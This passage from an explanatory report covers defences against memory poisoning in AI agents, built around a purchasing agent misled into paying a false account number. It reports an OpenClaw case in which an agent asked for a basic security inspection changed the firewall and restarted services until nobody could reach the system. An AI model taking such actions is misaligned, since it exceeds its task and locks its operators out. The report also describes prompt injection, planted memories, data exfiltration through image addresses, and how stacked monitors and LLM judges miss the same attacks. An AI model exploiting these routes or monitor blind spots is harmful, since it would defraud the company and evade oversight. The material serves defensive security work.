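Shen and colleagues built a guard that also checks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. This works when a policy has been revoked, but it could make the purchasing fraud worse because the false account number is newer than the genuine one. The guard would withhold the genuine number unless someone had already marked the false one as invalid.

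A gentler approach is to weaken suspicious memories gradually, so that a single false alarm needn't destroy a genuine entry. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes DREAM, a system that does this while strengthening harmless memories. But a weakened account number could still reach the payment tool if the memory holds no other number for that supplier, so suspicious bank details need to be blocked immediately.

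### Testing the clean-up

A successful delete command doesn't prove that the entry is gone. In Munirathinam's adapter for the memory system Cognee, deleting an entry by its identifier did nothing, because Cognee didn't expose the identifier that its delete function needed. Deletion can also remove too much. With three of the five adapters, an expiry rule with no conditions matched every entry, so operators should test deletion rules on a copy first.

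Wang and colleagues tested deletion by storing medical questions and answers and querying the agent before and after deleting some of them. The share of searches that returned deleted records fell from 100% to 0%, and the agent could still retrieve the remaining records. A test of the purchasing agent should include requests to pay the supplier and differently worded questions about the supplier's bank. The operator should repeat these checks after several new sessions, in case the software has summarised an old log or another agent has sent the number back.

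There is little evidence on how well recovery works when an agent's memory keeps changing. The test by Wang and colleagues included updates to summaries but had only four stages. RAGForensics searched fixed collections of documents. Lin and colleagues found few end-to-end tests of deletion, rollback or tracing on agent memories that update continuously.

### When the model has learned the fact

If the company has fine-tuned a model on the agent's past sessions, the false account number may also be in the model's weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove specific information from a model without retraining it from scratch. Wang and colleagues warn that cleaning only the memory or only the model can fail. If a deleted fact remains in the weights, the model can repeat it in a session and the software may save it to memory again, which they call backflow. Their method cleans the memory first,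 then trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the deleted material.

The paper also tests ways of cleaning the memory without changing the model, using medical exam questions. After the software deleted only the targeted entries, the agent still answered 88% of the questions about them correctly. This fell to 83% after rebuilding the search index and to 72% after rebuilding the whole memory from the entries it was meant to keep. A medical model can answer many such questions from general knowledge, so even perfect deletion wouldn't bring the rate close to zero. With the full method, the agent answered 71% correctly, but the paper reports the same result for deleting 100 and 1,000 items, so one of those labels must be wrong.

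*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three unlearning methods on facts about invented authors, scoring answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. With one method, Qwen3-8B's score on the facts it was meant to forget fell from 44% to 17%, but rose to 30% when the agent had a memory and to 37% when it had a memory and a search tool.

They conclude that memory can restore forgotten facts. However, with both additions, the score on facts the model was meant to keep also rose, from 19% to 63%, and according to a figure caption, the memory never contained the forgotten fact. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better-worded answers. They used a fixed memory and say their results don't cover memories that update continuously.

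### Payments and messages already sent

Rolling back memory doesn't undo a payment or a sent message. The company has to search the payment system for the false account number, ask the bank to recover the money and correct any messages that passed the number on. It should also check whether the agent changed the supplier register or gave anyone access to files. These checks have to cover all actions from day 3 onwards, including those of other agents that received the number.

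Rollback can also cause new mistakes. An agent restored to day 2 has no memory of the invoices it paid on days 3 to 30, and it might pay them again. Before restarting it, the operator should compare its open tasks with the payment system and the log of sent messages.

### Five requirements for recoverable memory

Recovery depends on records that the system made before anyone knew about the attack. Lin and colleagues propose five requirements, which they call verifiable memory governance, but they haven't built or tested a system that meets them.

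| Requirement | In plain words | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every entry has a known source that had permission to write it. | For every *m* in *M*: src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(*m*), *m*, *t*) = 1 |
| Provenance visibility | An investigator can trace every entry to its first write, through any summaries or merges. | For every *m* in *M*: Queryable(*m*) and LineageComplete(*m*) |
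| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the requesting party may see. | R(*q*, π, *M*) ⊆ {*m* in *M* : π ∈ scope(*m*)} |
| Rollback | The operator can restore an exact earlier state. | rollback(*M*, *t*₀) = the memory at *t*₀, where *t*₀ < *t* |
| Verified forgetting | After deletion, probing questions rarely recover the content. | Pr[Expose(*q*, F(*M*)) = 1] ≤ ε |

Here *M* is the memory at time *t*, *m* is an entry, ⊥ means a missing source, *q* is a query, π is the requesting party and F(*M*) is the memory after deletion.

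The rollback condition requires an exact copy of an earlier state but doesn't require that state to be safe, so a system could meet it by restoring the poisoned memory from day 10. Lin and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the operator must be able to restore every earlier state or only some.

In the last condition, ε is the highest acceptable chance that a random probing query exposes the deleted content. As with regression tests, showing that the chance is below 1% takes about 300 random probes that expose nothing. But this chance is averaged over the chosen kinds of query, so a rare trigger phrase could still retrieve the deleted content every time.

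Lin and colleagues argue that, for deletion by lineage, forgetting depends on rollback, rollback on provenance, and provenance on authorisation. They argue in detail only that provenance depends on authorisation. In their view, a lineage record is unreliable unless it starts from a source that the system verified at write time.

Forgetting doesn't require rollback, since an operator can wipe a memory or delete 16 linked entries without any snapshots. Rollback is useful if the deletion removes too much, but it can also conflict with forgetting, because a snapshot from before the deletion still contains the deleted content. If that content is poison, blocking the agent's access to the snapshot may be enough. If it is personal data, the company may have to remove it from the snapshot too, and could then no longer restore that exact earlier state.

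Rollback doesn't strictly need provenance either, since ordinary backup software can restore a database without a record of where its entries came from. The date of the poisoned entry may be enough to choose the day-2 snapshot. The operator does need provenance to recover the 1,104 good entries without checking each one by hand.

The case for the last dependence is stronger, but it needs only half of the authorisation requirement. The software must reliably identify the source of each entry, but the source doesn't need permission to write. For example, the software can accurately record that an entry came from an unverified email and that nobody approved it. If it can't identify the source, an attacker with direct access to the memory can label a forged entry as the agent's own work, and the lineage record will lead the investigator to the wrong source.

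## Combining controls across the stages

Few operators can install every control at once. The most urgent controls prevent irreversible harm, such as a fraudulent payment, or record information that can't be reconstructed later, such as the source of a memory entry. Filters and drift monitors can come afterwards.

### What to install at each stage

Stored knowledge has two rows in this table because a shared knowledge base and an agent's own memory need different controls. Long-term operation also has two, one for single actions and one for behaviour over weeks.

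| Stage | Main threats | First controls | What they can observe | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Hidden instructions, forged senders | Sender checks, source labels, a filter with few false alarms | One item, its sender and its route | Plausible false facts, attacks rewritten until they pass |
| Shared knowledge base | Poisoned documents, leaks between departments | Few writers, review of high-stakes documents, permissions applied in every search | Who submitted a document and what other documents state | A false document that an authorised person adds in good faith |
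| Agent memory | Planted instructions, false facts, bad skills | A short list of what the agent may store, a source and date for each entry, separate memory for each user | The proposed entry, its source and existing entries | False facts of a permitted kind, claims split across several entries |
| Actions | Payments, messages or publications based on bad data | Checks against an independent register, human approval for actions that are hard to reverse | The exact action and its arguments | Errors in the register, careless approvals |
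| Behaviour over time | Lost rules, learned shortcuts, slow attacks | Rules kept outside the agent's memory, fixed model versions, protected logs, snapshots, a reviewed baseline | Changes over weeks or months | A single harmful action, errors already in the baseline |

In AgentWard, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixed rules at startup and execution, and allow more room for a model's judgement on input, memory and decisions. For the purchasing agent, a model could help sort the incoming mail, but ordinary code should compare each payment with the supplier register.

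### An assistant with private memory and few tools

Suppose an assistant reads one employee's email, remembers her preferences and drafts replies that she sends herself. It can't pay or publish anything. The main risks are that a planted memory biases its advice or makes it leak her conversations. A sensible order would be:

1. Close the routes by which data could leave without her approval. For example, the assistant shouldn't load images from web addresses that it wrote itself, because an address can carry data.
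2. Limit the memory to preferences she has stated, and show her each new entry. A request that a link has filled in for her doesn't count as her own statement.
3. Record the source and date of every entry and keep snapshots, so that she can remove a bad entry and anything based on it.
4. Add a filter that labels or cleans suspicious content instead of blocking it.

Statistical monitoring would add little, because one person's assistant may take too few actions for a change to stand out. Reading a list of 30 memories once a month would take the user a few minutes. The assistant would learn less under these limits, but it could still look up an old email when she asks about it.

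### A company agent that can pay or publish

The purchasing agent needs a different order, because many people can write to its knowledge base and one mistake can cost money immediately:

1. Before connecting the payment tool, make it check each account against the supplier register and hold payments to new accounts for a person. The agent must not be able to edit the register.
2. Start recording sources, tool calls and their arguments, and take regular snapshots.
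3. Restrict who can add to the knowledge base, and review documents that contain bank details.
4. Keep bank details and access rights out of the agent's memory, and review new skills.
5. Add filters to incoming content.
6. Have someone check the facts in a few weeks of the agent's work, then use that period as the baseline for monitoring.
7. Rehearse a recovery by planting a harmless false entry and asking staff to find and remove every copy.

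Publishing is harder to protect than payments because software can look up an account number, but no register lists every claim that might appear in a press release. The agent could save a draft with the passages it relied on, and an editor could check both before release. If the agent writes 12 texts a day and each check takes 15 minutes, the editor needs three hours a day.

Both orders rest on reasoning about what each control can stop, not on experiments comparing different orders.

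### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a company installs three controls that each stop 80% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. If all three miss the same attacks, 20% get through, as with only one control.

Controls at different stages can easily miss the same attacks when some attacks are plausible false facts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, 800 contain commands and 200 contain only a false account number. An email filter, a filter on memory writes and a model that reviews the agent's plans might each catch all 800 commands and none of the false numbers. Together they would stop 80% of the attacks, no more than each would alone. If attackers then sent only false account numbers, all of the attacks would get through.

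Now the company adds a payment check that doesn't look for commands but catches 90% of the false account numbers. Tested alone, it stops only 180 of the 1,000 attacks, the fewest of the four controls. But adding it reduces the number of attacks that get past all the controls from 200 to 20, because it uses the supplier register, which the other three don't.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much real controls overlap, using 560 proposed agent actions that should have been blocked, such as deleting a production database. One control was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in text, and four others were LLM judges.

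| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the controls' separate rates. For the two judges, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The rules and the judge count as about 2.1 layers, while three judges from one vendor count as only 1.47. If the three controls in the first example overlapped as much as these three judges, about 9% of attacks (0.2^1.47) would get through instead of 0.8%.

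Using judges from different vendors helped little. Improving one control didn't necessarily help either. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

It isn't clear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, and Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Two detectors that read the same network had a failure correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above the level expected without a shared mechanism.

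Yang's test detected no correlation between the misses of the rules and the judges, but this doesn't show that they are independent. No attacker adapted to the controls, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set that they weren't designed for. Each control also received only the text of the proposed action. If the rules and the judges received only the purchasing agent's payment, neither could detect that the account number was false, so both would probably miss it.

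### What stacked controls cost

Adding different kinds of control reduces misses but can increase false alarms. If three controls each hold 5% of harmless tasks by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, together they hold

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If the controls all make the same mistakes, they hold only 5% of tasks. For an agent that does 200 tasks a day, that means 10 held tasks instead of about 29. At five minutes each, 29 reviews take almost two and a half hours.

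Evaluators also have to decide whether sending an action to a person counts as stopping it. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is misleading for a company with no one to review such actions.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four memory defences affected an agent's token use and accuracy when there was no attack. The agent read five long conversations and answered questions about them. All four defences together added 4.5% to its token use. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

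However, accuracy didn't show how often one defence withheld memories without good reason. The defence used an LLM to judge each retrieved memory, and it withheld at least one for 14.9% of questions. A blind review of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. In three of the other 48 cases, the agent gave a wrong answer where it had been right without the defence.

The provenance check had no drawbacks in this test because it never blocked anything. The conversations had no recorded sources, and the software treated every message as the user's. Trust labels can have much greater drawbacks in agents that act on outside data, as the FIDES results on AgentDojo show.

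Strict controls also delay genuine changes, so an invoice can go unpaid while staff confirm a supplier's new account.

### Tests of whole systems

There is much less evidence about complete sets of controls than about single ones. Ling and colleagues conclude that current defences don't combine well and that benchmarks underrepresent long-running agents.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate AgentWard, their five-layer defence for OpenClaw, with two case studies and report no overall success rate. In the first, a startup scan finds that a skill's files don't match its description. The evidence is too weak to justify blocking the skill, so the scan passes a warning to later layers, which stop the agent when it tries to read a sensitive file. In the second, an attack through a web page tries to plant instructions in the agent's memory files, and the memory layer blocks the write.

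The two cases show how one layer can respond when another flags something suspicious. But the prototype's developers chose both cases, and neither included an attacker who adapted to the defence. The prototype's input check looks for signs such as jailbreak phrases and dangerous instructions, and its execution check looks for dangerous commands. The false account number would probably pass both checks.

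*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, demonstrates five failures on OpenClaw. In one, which involves no attacker, a user asks for a basic security inspection, and the agent changes the firewall and restarts services until nobody can reach the system. The paper proposes five layers of defence, and a table marks which layers should cover each of 15 threats. These marks describe the design, not measured protection, and the study doesn't test the layers against adaptive attacks. Ten of the threats, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, have only one layer, so the design has no backup if that layer misses an attack.

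Other studies report how often attacks on such agents succeed. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw, and 113 (55%) succeeded. Attempts to send data out succeeded 80% of the time. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites success rates of 40–75% on ClawSafety, a set of 120 scenarios for personal agents.

These figures aren't directly comparable. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviewed 11 benchmarks and found that "attack success" can mean anything from choosing a malicious tool to changing an external system.

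Comparing an agent with and without a control helps in deciding whether to install that control. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) runs the same attack scenarios on OpenClaw with and without a layer that requires human approval for riskier actions. It measures the share of scenarios blocked, but not how much harmless work would also need approval.

*SafeHarness* (2026) tests a four-layer defence both with and without attacks. It also measures how often the agent completes a task safely under attack, so a system that refuses everything can't score well on this measure. Each of the five attack types mainly tests one layer. A harder test would follow a false fact from an email into memory and then to a payment based on it.

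### Official and industry guidance

The main government guidance on these risks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

Entry ASI06 in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers memory and context poisoning. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the core issue is that an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. PointGuard AI, which sells controls against such poisoning, lists defences in *OWASP ASI06*. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, including the poisoning of retrieved documents and agent memory.

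| Guidance | Incoming content | Stored knowledge | Long-term operation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Verify and sign datasets before using them | Track sources, control access, encrypt data, keep a signed record of changes | Monitor for unusual behaviour, repeat risk assessments, delete data securely | No |
| OWASP ASI06, with PointGuard AI's list of defences | Check content before writing it to memory | Separate memory by user and tenant, score sources | Reduce reliance on unverified entries over time, have people review high-risk memories | No |
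| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection techniques | Techniques for poisoning retrieval and memory | Attackers' later steps, such as sending data out | No |

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review the joint guidance, which suits datasets better than an agent's incoming documents. The guidance recommends verifying data before ingestion and strongly considering a formal certificate from each dataset provider. A company could do this for a dataset it buys once a year, but not for 2,000 documents a day. The guidance divides an AI system's life into six stages, none of them specifically for an agent writing to its own memory.

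Under the guidance, the output of an AI system should generally have the same security classification as its input. This rule is for sensitive data, but it also suits agents. Applied to trust, it would keep a summary of an unverified email untrusted. The guidance also recommends an append-only database where feasible, but allows for companies that need to delete old material.

The defences against ASI06 fit agents more closely, but the company still has to decide details such as how quickly to discount an unverified entry. Kiteworks describes Agent Memory Guard as the reference implementation for the OWASP list, but the tool's detectors are weak at recognising false facts.

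Teams can use ATLAS as a checklist by assigning a control and a test to each relevant attack technique. Batzolis and colleagues note that it suits threat hunting but doesn't link techniques to governance requirements or cover retiring a system. They also find that three broader frameworks don't show how their requirements relate to specific stages of an AI system's life: the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, the certifiable standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the binding EU AI Act.

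NIST is developing more specific guidance as control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls adapted from a general baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". SP 800-53, the underlying catalogue of controls, is mandatory for US federal systems, but the only overlay outline NIST has released so far covers predictive AI, not agents.
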